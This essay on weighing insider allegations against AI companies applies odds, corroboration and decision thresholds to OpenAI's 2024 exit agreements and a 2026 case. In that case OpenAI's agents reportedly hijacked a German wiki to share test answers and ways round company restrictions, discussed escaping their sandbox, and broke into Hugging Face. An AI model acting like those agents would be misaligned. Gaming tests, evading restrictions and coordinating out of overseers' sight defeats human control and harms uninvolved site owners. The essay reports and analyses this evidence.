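# How to tell insider warnings from coordinated attacks on AI developers

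## What has to be told apart, and what each mistake costs

People who have worked for AI developers sometimes accuse them of recklessness, concealment or dishonesty. The companies and their allies sometimes answer that the accusation is part of an organised campaign. Either side may be right, because employees have exposed real wrongdoing at large companies, and states, rivals and hired agencies have run covert campaigns against companies. Journalists, regulators and ordinary readers therefore have to decide how much evidence to require before believing, publishing or acting on an allegation, and they usually have to do so before anyone has proved anything.

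In a typical exchange from September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was "acting responsibly". He wrote that they were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with everyone's lives. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the response. Some of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him, and dozens of members of Congress called for action. Parker Thayer, a researcher who had looked at which accounts spread the post in its first minutes, saw the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" in favour of regulation. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called it a "psy op".

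Coxon's accusation was about what two companies were doing, and Thayer replied with a claim about who had passed on Coxon's words and who funded those people. The two claims do not contradict each other, so both men could be right or both wrong.

### Truth, sincerity and publicity

An *insider* is a current or former employee, contractor or board member with access that outsiders lack. An *allegation* is a specific claim of wrongdoing, danger or concealment that could be true or false. An *insider warning* is an allegation that an insider takes to the public, a journalist or an authority. A *coordinated reputational attack* is an organised effort to damage a company's reputation while hiding who is behind it or spreading claims without regard to their truth.

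Organisation alone does not make an accusation an attack. An accuser may hire a lawyer, consult a press adviser and pick a good week for the announcement, but if she acts under her own name and has decent grounds for her allegations, she meets neither condition in the definition. A case can also be both a warning and an attack, because a competent attacker would rather use true material than false, and an insider with a true story may accept help from the company's enemies.

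Anyone who alleges a campaign should also be able to name who ran it, whom it targeted and what they wanted. Ough reports that, according to some critics, public alarm would suit Anthropic and OpenAI because it would bring regulation so expensive that smaller competitors could never catch up. On that theory, the supposed campaign was not an attack on Anthropic.

A dispute of this kind raises the questions of whether the claim is true, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether somebody secretly organised the publicity. People often present evidence on one of these as evidence on another. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from inflating Anthropic's valuation. That removes one motive for lying and so bears on his sincerity, but he could be sincere and still be wrong that AI companies are gambling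 with people's lives.

An accuser's sincerity gives little reason to believe a claim if the accuser had no access to the facts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes shut, who hears someone nearby describe the passing traffic. When he opens his eyes, he sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, and he no longer has a reason to believe the descriptions, however sincere the speaker is. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) adds that interests can bias people's judgement even when they aren't lying. He cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The same suspicion has to apply to a company's spokesman, who normally has more money at stake than the accuser.

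Crossing truth with organisation gives four possibilities, and all of them have occurred.

| | No hidden organiser | Hidden organiser |
|---|---|---|
| **Allegation true** | OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024: documents confirmed that departing staff risked losing vested equity if they would not sign | Wirecard, the German payments company: the fraud was real, and some of the accusers were short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) who published without giving their names |
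| **Allegation false** | *Rolling Stone*'s 2014 story of a gang rape at a university, which the magazine withdrew | The invented accusation that a woman took to *The Washington Post* in 2017; the paper traced her to Project Veritas, a group that runs undercover stings |

People forget the top right-hand cell. Proof of a hidden organiser moves a case from the left column to the right but doesn't change its row. Coxon's accusation can't be placed in any cell yet, because people still dispute who, if anyone, organised its publicity, and because part of what he alleged is about the future.

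### Four kinds of claim

That last difficulty is a general one. "Is it true?" calls for different work depending on what sort of thing the accuser has asserted.

Some claims report an event, such as managers overruling a safety team or an agent breaking into a server on a given night. Records and other people who were present can settle these. Goldman notes that a juror with no idea who committed a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and had the eyesight to see it. An outsider can likewise often establish in a day whether an insider held the job, had the login or sat in the meeting.

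Other claims are about what a document says, and these are the easiest to check. Somebody has to obtain the document, confirm that it is genuine and read all of it. It is easy to infer too much from the document. A genuine memo in which an engineer predicts a disaster proves that she made the prediction, and perhaps that her managers knew of it, but not that she was right.

Claims about a person's motive or character are much harder to check. No single record can show that a chief executive is dishonest or that a company does not care about safety. The checker has to break the claim into events, verify them, and then look for times when the same person behaved well, which accusers seldom mention. Two people who agree on every event may still honestly disagree about the person's character.

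A forecast can't be checked when it is made, but a reader can ask what it rests on and how the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out. Goldman notes that a layman may be unable to check a statement at one date and easily able to at another. In his example, only an astronomer could have predicted in 2000 that there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. He thinks track records of such predictions may be the best evidence a layman ever gets about experts. By the time everyone can check a forecast of catastrophe, it is too late for the check to be useful, so readers have to rely on the speaker's record on smaller, earlier predictions and on the quality of the reasons.

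Real accusations mix different kinds of claim. Saying that the companies are racing is a claim about conduct, calling them irresponsible is a judgement of character, and saying that they are gambling with lives depends on a forecast. Combining claims also lowers the probability that all of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a plaintiff who proves each of two independent claims to a probability of 0.7. The probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A reporter with good evidence of what a company did and fair evidence of why it did it may therefore still have a story that probably contains an error.

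### Weighing evidence by odds

Probability theory has a simple rule for how far a new piece of evidence should move a belief. It works with odds: a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds express belief in a hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior odds express it afterwards. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) defines the likelihood ratio as the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above one raises belief, a ratio below one lowers it, and a ratio of exactly one, where the evidence is equally likely either way, should leave it unchanged.

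Suppose a reader starts at even odds on an allegation, then learns that the accuser has hired a publicist. Suppose also that publicists are behind 60% of true allegations and 80% of false ones. (These percentages, like all the others in the table below, are invented.) The ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.75, and belief falls to 0.75/1.75, or 43%. The accuser then produces an authentic internal document that supports the claim. If such documents accompany 40% of true allegations and 4% of false ones, the ratio for this evidence is 10.

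| Finding (all figures invented) | Share of true allegations | Share of false allegations | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired publicist | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 43% |
| Authentic document | 40% | 4% | 10 | 91% |
| Publicist and document | 24% | 3.2% | 7.5 | 88% |
| No publicist | 40% | 20% | 2 | 67% |
| No document | 60% | 96% | 0.63 | 38% |

Having a publicist lowers belief in the documented allegation by three percentage points. Belief with the document in hand would still be high if the publicist's ratio were different: 83% at a ratio of 0.5 and 90% at 0.9. To cancel the document's effect, publicists would have to be ten times as common behind false allegations as behind true ones. That is hard to believe, because people with true stories about rich companies have every reason to hire help. The bottom row shows that, with these figures, lacking a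 document counts against an accuser slightly more than having a publicist does.

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if allegations with publicists come with documents as often as those without, both among true allegations and among false ones. If publicists mostly take on clients who already have documents, the combined figure will be wrong.

People can also read the percentages backwards. Starting from even odds, an allegation with a publicist is 57% likely to be false, even though 80% of false allegations have one. Lawyers call confusing these two percentages the prosecutor's fallacy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, blood from a crime scene matches a defendant, and an unrelated person would match 5% of the time. If the prior probability that the blood was his was 1%, the match raises it to about 17%, whereas the fallacy would give 95%.

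Philosophers of testimony have long argued over a version of the question of where the prior should come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker only if he has positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Their opponents hold that a speaker's word deserves belief unless something counts against it. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* summarises C. A. J. Coady's bolder argument for trusting testimony, which is that a public language would be impossible if people's reports were not generally reliable.

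None of this helps much with a disputed allegation, and companies tend to deny allegations against them. As Goldman observes, a default right to believe what people tell us gives no guidance when two of them contradict each other. A better starting point is the base rate, the share of comparable allegations that have proved true. The limited real figures come from the outcome records of whistleblower programmes. The same authentic document would raise a reader's estimate that an allegation is true from 50% to 91%, but from 10% to only 53%.

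However, a base rate alone should not decide a particular case. In a standard puzzle in legal theory, a bus runs down a woman in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. That company is the likely culprit, yet hardly anyone thinks it should lose a lawsuit on that figure alone. Similarly, a high success rate for whistleblowers in general is not enough to find a particular company guilty, nor is a long history of smear campaigns enough to clear it.

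### When a second witness adds nothing

Corroboration is support for a claim from evidence that does not depend on the person who made it. This independence is the most important part of the definition. Suppose a witness's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises belief in her claim from 50% to 80%. If a second witness with the same ratio saw the event himself, the ratios multiply to 16 and belief rises to 94%, but if he is only repeating what she told him, belief stays at 80%.

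Goldman proves the point. For two witnesses X and Y, the combined likelihood ratio is the product of two fractions:

[P(X asserts it, if true) / P(X asserts it, if false)] × [P(Y asserts it, if true and X asserts it) / P(Y asserts it, if false and X asserts it)]

If Y believes whatever X believes, the numerator and denominator of the second fraction both equal one, so the fraction has no effect. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as he is as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's word carries some weight of its own when he could have caught X's mistake, either because he observed the matter separately or because he examined X's reasons and might have rejected them. If Y would back X 90% of the time when X is right and 45% of the time when X is wrong, he contributes a ratio of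 2, which raises belief from 80% to 89%.

Twenty accounts that post the same accusation from the same script count as one witness at most. The same is true when a company's spokesman, its investor and a friendly columnist all repeat that the accuser is a front.

Mistakes about independence have sent people to prison. At the trial of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman accused of murdering her two infant sons, the paediatrician Roy Meadow put the chance of one cot death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He squared that figure to get 1 in 73 million for two. But genes or surroundings that cause one such death in a family may well cause another, so the multiplication was probably unsound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a textbook example. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

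In *When experts disagree* (2007), David Coady (not the Coady of the previous section) argues that Goldman's principle does not hold in general, that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that counting heads deserves a qualified defence. He has a point. A colleague who repeats an accusation because she has worked beside the accuser for years and knows him to be careful adds a little, since her trust is evidence about him. But it is not evidence of the event, so nobody should count it as a second sighting.

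Agreement between witnesses can be much stronger evidence when they are really independent. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, analyse "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an implausible report from several independent witnesses earns more confidence than a plausible one would. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes the kind of case that shows why, in which several witnesses, each as likely to be a liar as not, separately name the same man out of ten suspects. Two liars who each pick a name at random will agree one time in ten, and three will agree one time in a hundred. The odder the shared story, the more different stories independent liars could have told, and the less likely they were to agree by chance. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) shows that two testimonies that prove nothing on their own can jointly support a claim when they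 agree on incidental details.

None of that holds if the witnesses have talked to each other. *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson, 2013) traces this point to the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who held in 1946 that agreement is weak evidence of truth unless the witnesses are independent and each is at least somewhat reliable. Later proofs largely support him. Other proofs show that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of stories is more likely to be true. This is a problem for jurors, who tend to pick the most coherent story, according to Schubert and Olsson, and for readers of long magazine investigations. A well-rehearsed campaign may produce accounts that fit together better than honest memories do.

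Former colleagues at an AI company are a middle case. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon's post by agreeing with him. Hubinger has his own access and could have disagreed at less risk to his career, so he is plainly not just repeating Coxon. But Goldman also warns that people in one field often take their views from the same third parties, even when neither has influenced the other. Hubinger's agreement therefore adds some support to Coxon's warning, though less than it would if the two had never read the same papers or worked in the same building.

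### How sure is sure enough

Suppose the evidence is in and belief stands at some probability p. Whether p is high enough depends on what the reader means to do. Let A be the cost of false acceptance, acting on an allegation that is untrue, and D the cost of false dismissal, ignoring one that is true. Acting goes wrong only if the allegation is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Holding back goes wrong only if the allegation is true, so its expected cost is p × D. Acting is the cheaper course when

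(1 − p) × A < p × D

Adding p × A to both sides gives A < p × (A + D), and therefore

p > A / (A + D)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt required to convict is 0.9. In a civil suit, where the two possible mistakes are arguably equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

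For an allegation against a company, A and D change with each possible response. An inquiry that finds nothing wastes some staff time and causes some worry, but if the regulator doesn't open one, nobody may ever investigate. If A is 1 and D is 19, again using invented figures, a regulator should open an inquiry at any probability above 5%. A wrongful fine or lost licence does damage that an apology can't repair, whereas a regulator who holds off on a sanction can keep investigating and impose it later, so the harm from waiting is mostly delay. With A at 9 and D at 1, the threshold for a sanction is 90%. Publication falls between the two, and a ratio of 3 to 1 would put its threshold at 75%.

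On these figures, the allegation with a publicist and no other evidence has a 43% chance of being true, which is enough to justify an inquiry but not publication. With the document added, the probability rises to 88%, enough to publish and just short of enough to punish. Even a sceptic who starts at 10% and drops to 8% on hearing about the publicist should still open an inquiry. A PR operation behind the allegation may be a fair reason not to fine a company, but it is a very poor reason not to investigate. If the alleged danger is immediate, delay could allow harm, so a temporary halt may be justified on evidence that would not support a fine.

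The formula counts the harm from mistakes but ignores the benefits of correct decisions, which fuller versions include. A threshold of 0.9 also does not guarantee one wrongful sanction for every nine wrongful escapes, since that ratio depends on the mix of cases that come in. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe objected in 1971 that jurors using formulas would come to see their task as mechanical. Dale Nance makes a more practical point, that a verdict should rest on all the evidence one would expect from a conscientious investigation. A belief of 91% based on one leaked document and an hour's reading is less well supported than a belief of 91% formed after the company has had its chance to reply, but the formula gives the same result for both.

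The threshold also applies to a company that publicly calls an accuser the front for a campaign. The company is making its own allegation, against an individual who is usually less able to withstand one. It needs evidence that someone organised the campaign, and the fast spread of the accuser's claim is only weak evidence of that.

### Who pays for the mistakes

False acceptance first harms the accused company and, more severely, its employees, since a firm can survive a false story that ends a manager's career. The publisher may also be held liable, as *Rolling Stone* was when a jury awarded damages against it. An accuser who was sincere but wrong has given up a job for nothing. Editors who remember the false story may be slower to believe the next whistleblower, even if that person's story is true. The public may get rules against a danger that never existed.

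False dismissal harms the public most, because the danger or fraud continues. Wirecard's shareholders lost nearly all of their investment when the company collapsed in 2020. The accuser loses their job and, if people believed the company's response, their reputation for honesty. The company may suffer too, if a fault it could have fixed grows until it can't be fixed. Potential whistleblowers see what happened and keep quiet. This last harm is the easiest to leave out of D, because nobody records the warnings that people decided not to give.

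The people who make the decision rarely bear A and D in the same proportions as everyone else. An editor can lose a libel suit over a false story, but no one sues her over a true one she didn't publish, so her threshold will tend to be higher than is best for the public. A regulator who has publicly vouched for a company has a similar reason to wait. Somebody who reposts an accusation, or the claim that it is all a psy op, bears neither A nor D and so can repost without applying any threshold.

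## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024: an allegation settled by documents

The complaint that former OpenAI employees raised in May 2024 was easier to check than Coxon's because most of it concerned the terms of a contract. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had admitted that it had threatened people's shares in its exit papers, apologised, and begun to withdraw the terms. The papers did not settle whether its chief executive, Sam Altman, had known about the threat, though they proved the rest of the complaint.

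### What departing staff had to sign

In the middle of that month, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. The two had led the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping future superintelligent systems safe. Leike's entire resignation message was "I resigned." Outsiders wondered whether they were protesting against some secret project, and very few former employees would talk.

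*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that exit agreements could explain why former employees were quiet. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

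*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes some of the clauses. A departing employee had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". They could not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and they were liable for all the damages the company might incur if they did. On its face, the ban covered true statements as well as lies, since a true statement can be derogatory.

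Piper also had a witness willing to be named, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He confirmed that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing. Fortune (2024) quoted another former employee who had signed more than a year earlier and said the only reason was to avoid a financial loss.

OpenAI first replied after publication, saying that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. This did not contradict Piper, who had reported a threat, because a company can frighten people with a penalty for years without imposing it. The reply is also compatible with Kokotajlo's account, if he left expecting to lose his equity and the company had not yet taken it. Piper's sources told her they understood the promise to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it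 was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity.

### How the documents were checked

Authenticating a document means establishing that it is what its supplier says it is. The usual checks are to ask how the supplier got it, compare it with copies from other people, see whether it fits with records known to be genuine, and ask the supposed author about it.

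Piper's second story, which Vox published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Former employees had the papers they supplied because the company had sent them. One man declined to sign his first termination agreement and found a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers in which it dropped the threat to cancel his equity, but said he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales that are the main way for staff of a private company to turn their equity into money. It cited the incorporation documents of the company that holds staff equity as its authority. Piper followed that citation to the documents, found the powers OpenAI had described, and checked who had signed them.

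Her account of the reporting mentions no forensic examination, and the company's behaviour made one unnecessary. Altman had already conceded that the clause existed. When Vox showed OpenAI the signed papers, the company apologised and did not call any of them forged. A company shown a forged contract would almost certainly say it was forged, so an apology is very strong evidence that the contract is real. Vox also published the key documents, so anyone who had received the same papers could compare them.

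A contract shows what a company could do to people, but other records, in this case emails, are needed to show what it did. OpenAI gave at least two departing employees seven days to sign. When one asked for another two weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone and that the company was going "by the book". Piper asked four specialists in employment and labour law whether that was true. One of them, Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

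### The reversal and the complaint to the SEC

OpenAI told Vox on 22 May that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It said it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the message sent the next day, which promised that the company would not cancel vested units whether or not the recipient had signed.

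OpenAI said this was an oversight that it was already correcting. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. The exact dates of the emails to departing employees would help to test this account. Piper dates at least one of them to spring 2024, and if representatives were still pressing people to sign after the team had noticed the problem, OpenAI's explanation would be less credible.

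In June one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they followed the complaint with a letter to the agency's chair on 1 July. Their argument was narrower than the public one and relied on federal rules that forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report possible violations to the SEC. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's terms made no exception for such reports, required the company's consent before anyone passed confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. They added that the SEC had punished another company over similar terms even though that company had agreed to correct them, so OpenAI's reversal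 did not close the matter.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) presents the illegality as a fact, but it is a press release from the whistleblowers' lawyers. The documents prove the wording, but the SEC or a court would have to decide whether that wording broke the rule.

Neither appears to have reached one. According to The Washington Post, the whistleblowers' lawyer said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the paper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. On 1 August Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements and for the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation since 2023. No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements seems to have become public by December 2026. The agency still enforces the rule. Morrison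 Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a fine for the retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements had discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing. The lack of a public result for OpenAI could mean that the SEC found no violation, gave the case low priority, or did not investigate thoroughly, so it should change a reader's opinion very little.

### Who knew

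In a post on 18 May 2024, Altman admitted that the provision had been in the exit papers. He denied that the company had ever clawed anything back, and the Vox documents don't show that it had. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", four days before Vox published the signatures.

| Document | Signed by | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | A leaver had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity |
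| Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | The lifelong ban, in return only for equity the leaver had already earned |
| Incorporation documents of the company holding staff equity, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman | Equity vanished without a release within 60 days; the company could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who might sell |

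Altman's signature was therefore on the papers that gave the company its power over equity, while Lightcap's was on the agreement that imposed the ban. News coverage soon blurred this distinction. Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* later reported that he had denied knowing of the agreements until documents surfaced with his signature. A reader could easily take this to mean that he had signed the agreements themselves.

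Altman's signature on the incorporation papers is weak evidence that he knew about the clause, because a chief executive has to sign a new entity's papers whether or not he has read them. It does show that he was given a document containing the clause. His denial is also ambiguous. By "this" he could have meant the clause itself or staff's use of it to pressure people, and the incorporation papers are not evidence that he knew about the pressure. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge and received no direct answer. Better evidence would be an email explaining the clause to him, his comments on a draft, or the recollection of a lawyer who took him through it.

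The case against Kwon is stronger. According to Vox, he, like Altman, said he had not known about the provision, but he had signed a letter that plainly stated the condition.

In an April 2025 court filing, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying. Markov was one of twelve former employees who asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Futurism, he described an all-hands meeting, shortly before Vox published the papers, at which Altman told staff that he had not known about the clause. Markov concluded that Altman had lied outright to staff about his part in it and was "a person of low integrity". He also made the much wider claim that Altman was probably lying to them about other important things.

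As an employee, Markov could report what Altman told the meeting, and many colleagues could confirm or correct his account. His belief that Altman was lying is a different kind of evidence, because he inferred it from the sequence of denial and signed documents, which any reader of Vox could also follow. Markov and Vox are therefore not independent sources on what Altman knew.

Markov was by then working at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and his declaration supported a lawsuit by the owner of another. Sharon Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reports his answer that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, so he had interests on both sides. OpenAI did not comment directly on his claims about Altman, though its statement mentioned that some of the twelve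 now worked at Anthropic. The judge later refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her, so her refusal did not decide whether Markov was right.

### What silence was worth

An outsider who concluded before May 2024 that little was wrong at OpenAI, because few of its hundreds of former employees had complained, would have been assuming that they were free to complain. Suppose that without a ban on speaking out, a former employee would do so 30% of the time if there were serious wrongdoing and 5% of the time if there were not, and that a ban cuts these figures to 3% and 0.5%.

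| All figures invented | Speaks out if wrongdoing | Speaks out if none | Likelihood ratio of one person's silence | Belief in wrongdoing after ten stay silent, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 30% | 5% | 0.74 | 5% |
| Ban | 3% | 0.5% | 0.97 | 44% |

Without the ban, the silence of ten leavers would nearly clear the company, but with the ban it is almost no evidence either way. This assumes that the ten decided separately; friends who left together and took the same legal advice would count for fewer. Criticism has a likelihood ratio of 6 in both rows, so on these figures the ban removes almost all the value of silence as evidence and leaves the value of criticism unchanged. The agreement never forbade praise, which tilted what the public heard further in OpenAI's favour. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders couldn't know to discount the silence.

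*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, including some who had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI. It proposed adapting a practice of some internet companies, which post a notice that they have never received a secret government order and remove it if one arrives. Former staff who were free to speak would say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more informative. When the post appeared, only five people had reported that OpenAI had released them. One man offered a possible reason for the low number. His release lifted the ban on criticism but still barred him from mentioning the agreement, so he had to ask the company for permission to say he was free.

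The ban may have deterred people less than its wording suggests. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, argued that the post interpreted one clause too broadly, and its writers conceded that he might be right. Another signatory replied that they had assumed the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and had never thought about losing equity. This person believed that other pressures did more to keep researchers quiet, including ordinary confidentiality agreements, the fear of losing a lab's cooperation, and the wish to look neutral.

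Those pressures outlasted the ban. OpenAI (2026) states that employees may report concerns to government agencies, including the SEC, but that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A former employee who says nothing about the company's internal work may have nothing to report or may be keeping a lawful promise. A reporter can often narrow that down by asking what the former employee signed and which subjects she may discuss.

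## OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, 2026: public records and unnamed employees

In September 2026 OpenAI was again accused of secrecy. Outsiders had been able to read its exit agreements only after former employees handed them over, but this time much of the evidence had been on public websites all summer. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, published by Reuters on 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported that DseWiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers, had been taken over by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The agents had used the wiki as a message board to share test answers and advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions. Two unnamed people said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout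 from a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

As the story spread, it came to include three claims: that the incident happened, that OpenAI knew about it, and that the company pressed its staff to stay silent. The evidence is overwhelming for the first claim and strong for the second, though it is uncertain when OpenAI found out. The third is still in dispute, and Reuters did not report it in that form.

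Each claim depends on the one before, since nobody can cover up an event that didn't happen. To use invented figures, suppose a reader puts the event at 99%, OpenAI's knowledge of it at 95% if it happened, and pressure on staff at 50% if OpenAI knew. The probability of the whole story is then 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 47%. The reader would be wrong to conclude that the whole story must be true because the messages are on the wiki, or to dismiss all of it because OpenAI denied the last part.

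### What anyone could check

DseWiki's moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, but four researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. The four were Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the agents had used more than 3,700 names.

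The researchers released their data with the report. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes turning it into a searchable database within hours. Anyone could then count the posts, which was useful because the published figures soon varied. Reuters had given more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, and the researchers counted about 18,000 posts across all the sites they had found. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) put all 18,000 on DseWiki, and five days later Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about nearly 20,000 there. The discrepancies don't matter much to the allegation, but they show that the later accounts repeated one report, with mistakes, and shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

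Anyone who suspected the researchers of making up their wiki data would want to see traces that they didn't control, and other people soon found some. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the findings of six sets of investigators. Their counts differed, and Reuters could not verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above ten. Many had searched for text or usernames from the German wiki, so they had not discovered the swarm independently, though the matching posts were on servers that belonged to other people.

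Some site owners had their own evidence. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, told Reuters that the wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, investigated and found unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI operated.

All this shows that automated agents wrote the messages, but not whose agents they were. About half the accounts on DseWiki had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names are good evidence that the agents didn't belong to another company, which would have had no obvious reason to name them after OpenAI. They don't help rule out a hoax, however, because a hoaxer would have chosen the same names.

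A hoax was also unlikely, because the hoaxer would have had to produce thousands of messages about obscure statistical questions, put them on a site that hardly anyone read, and wait for somebody to notice. The researchers told Reuters they came across the messages in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised agents.

About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other customers, so the addresses add only a little evidence linking the edits to OpenAI.

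*OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Satter, 2026) reports that on 5 September OpenAI said its agents had appropriated wiki sites as impromptu message boards. Like the company's apology over the exit agreements, this admission is very strong evidence, and it removed the remaining doubt.

The researchers gave their report exclusively to Reuters and published it on the day of the Reuters story. Both they and Reuters declined to let OpenAI read it beforehand. Readers could fairly call this coordinated, but it does not meet the definition of a coordinated reputational attack, because the researchers signed their work and released the data behind it. Holding the report back did leave readers that day without an informed reply to weigh against the accusation. OpenAI's first response was that it could not meaningfully answer findings it had not been able to review.

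### When OpenAI knew

The best public evidence that OpenAI knew about the editing is the record of visits to the wiki. According to SiliconANGLE, IP addresses on OpenAI's San Francisco network first appeared on 21 June, and the visitors browsed the site as a person would. The editing stopped the next day. An outsider can choose any username but cannot easily browse from inside OpenAI's network, so these visits are much harder to fake than the account names.

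The timing could be a coincidence. The agents had been posting for 30 days, from 24 May to 22 June. If the first visit was unrelated to the stop and equally likely to fall on any of those days, it had roughly a 1 in 30 chance of falling on the day before the stop. Suppose that if someone at OpenAI found the wiki and shut the agents down, the stop would come the next day 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 ÷ (1/30), or 18, which would raise the probability of that explanation from 50% to about 95%.

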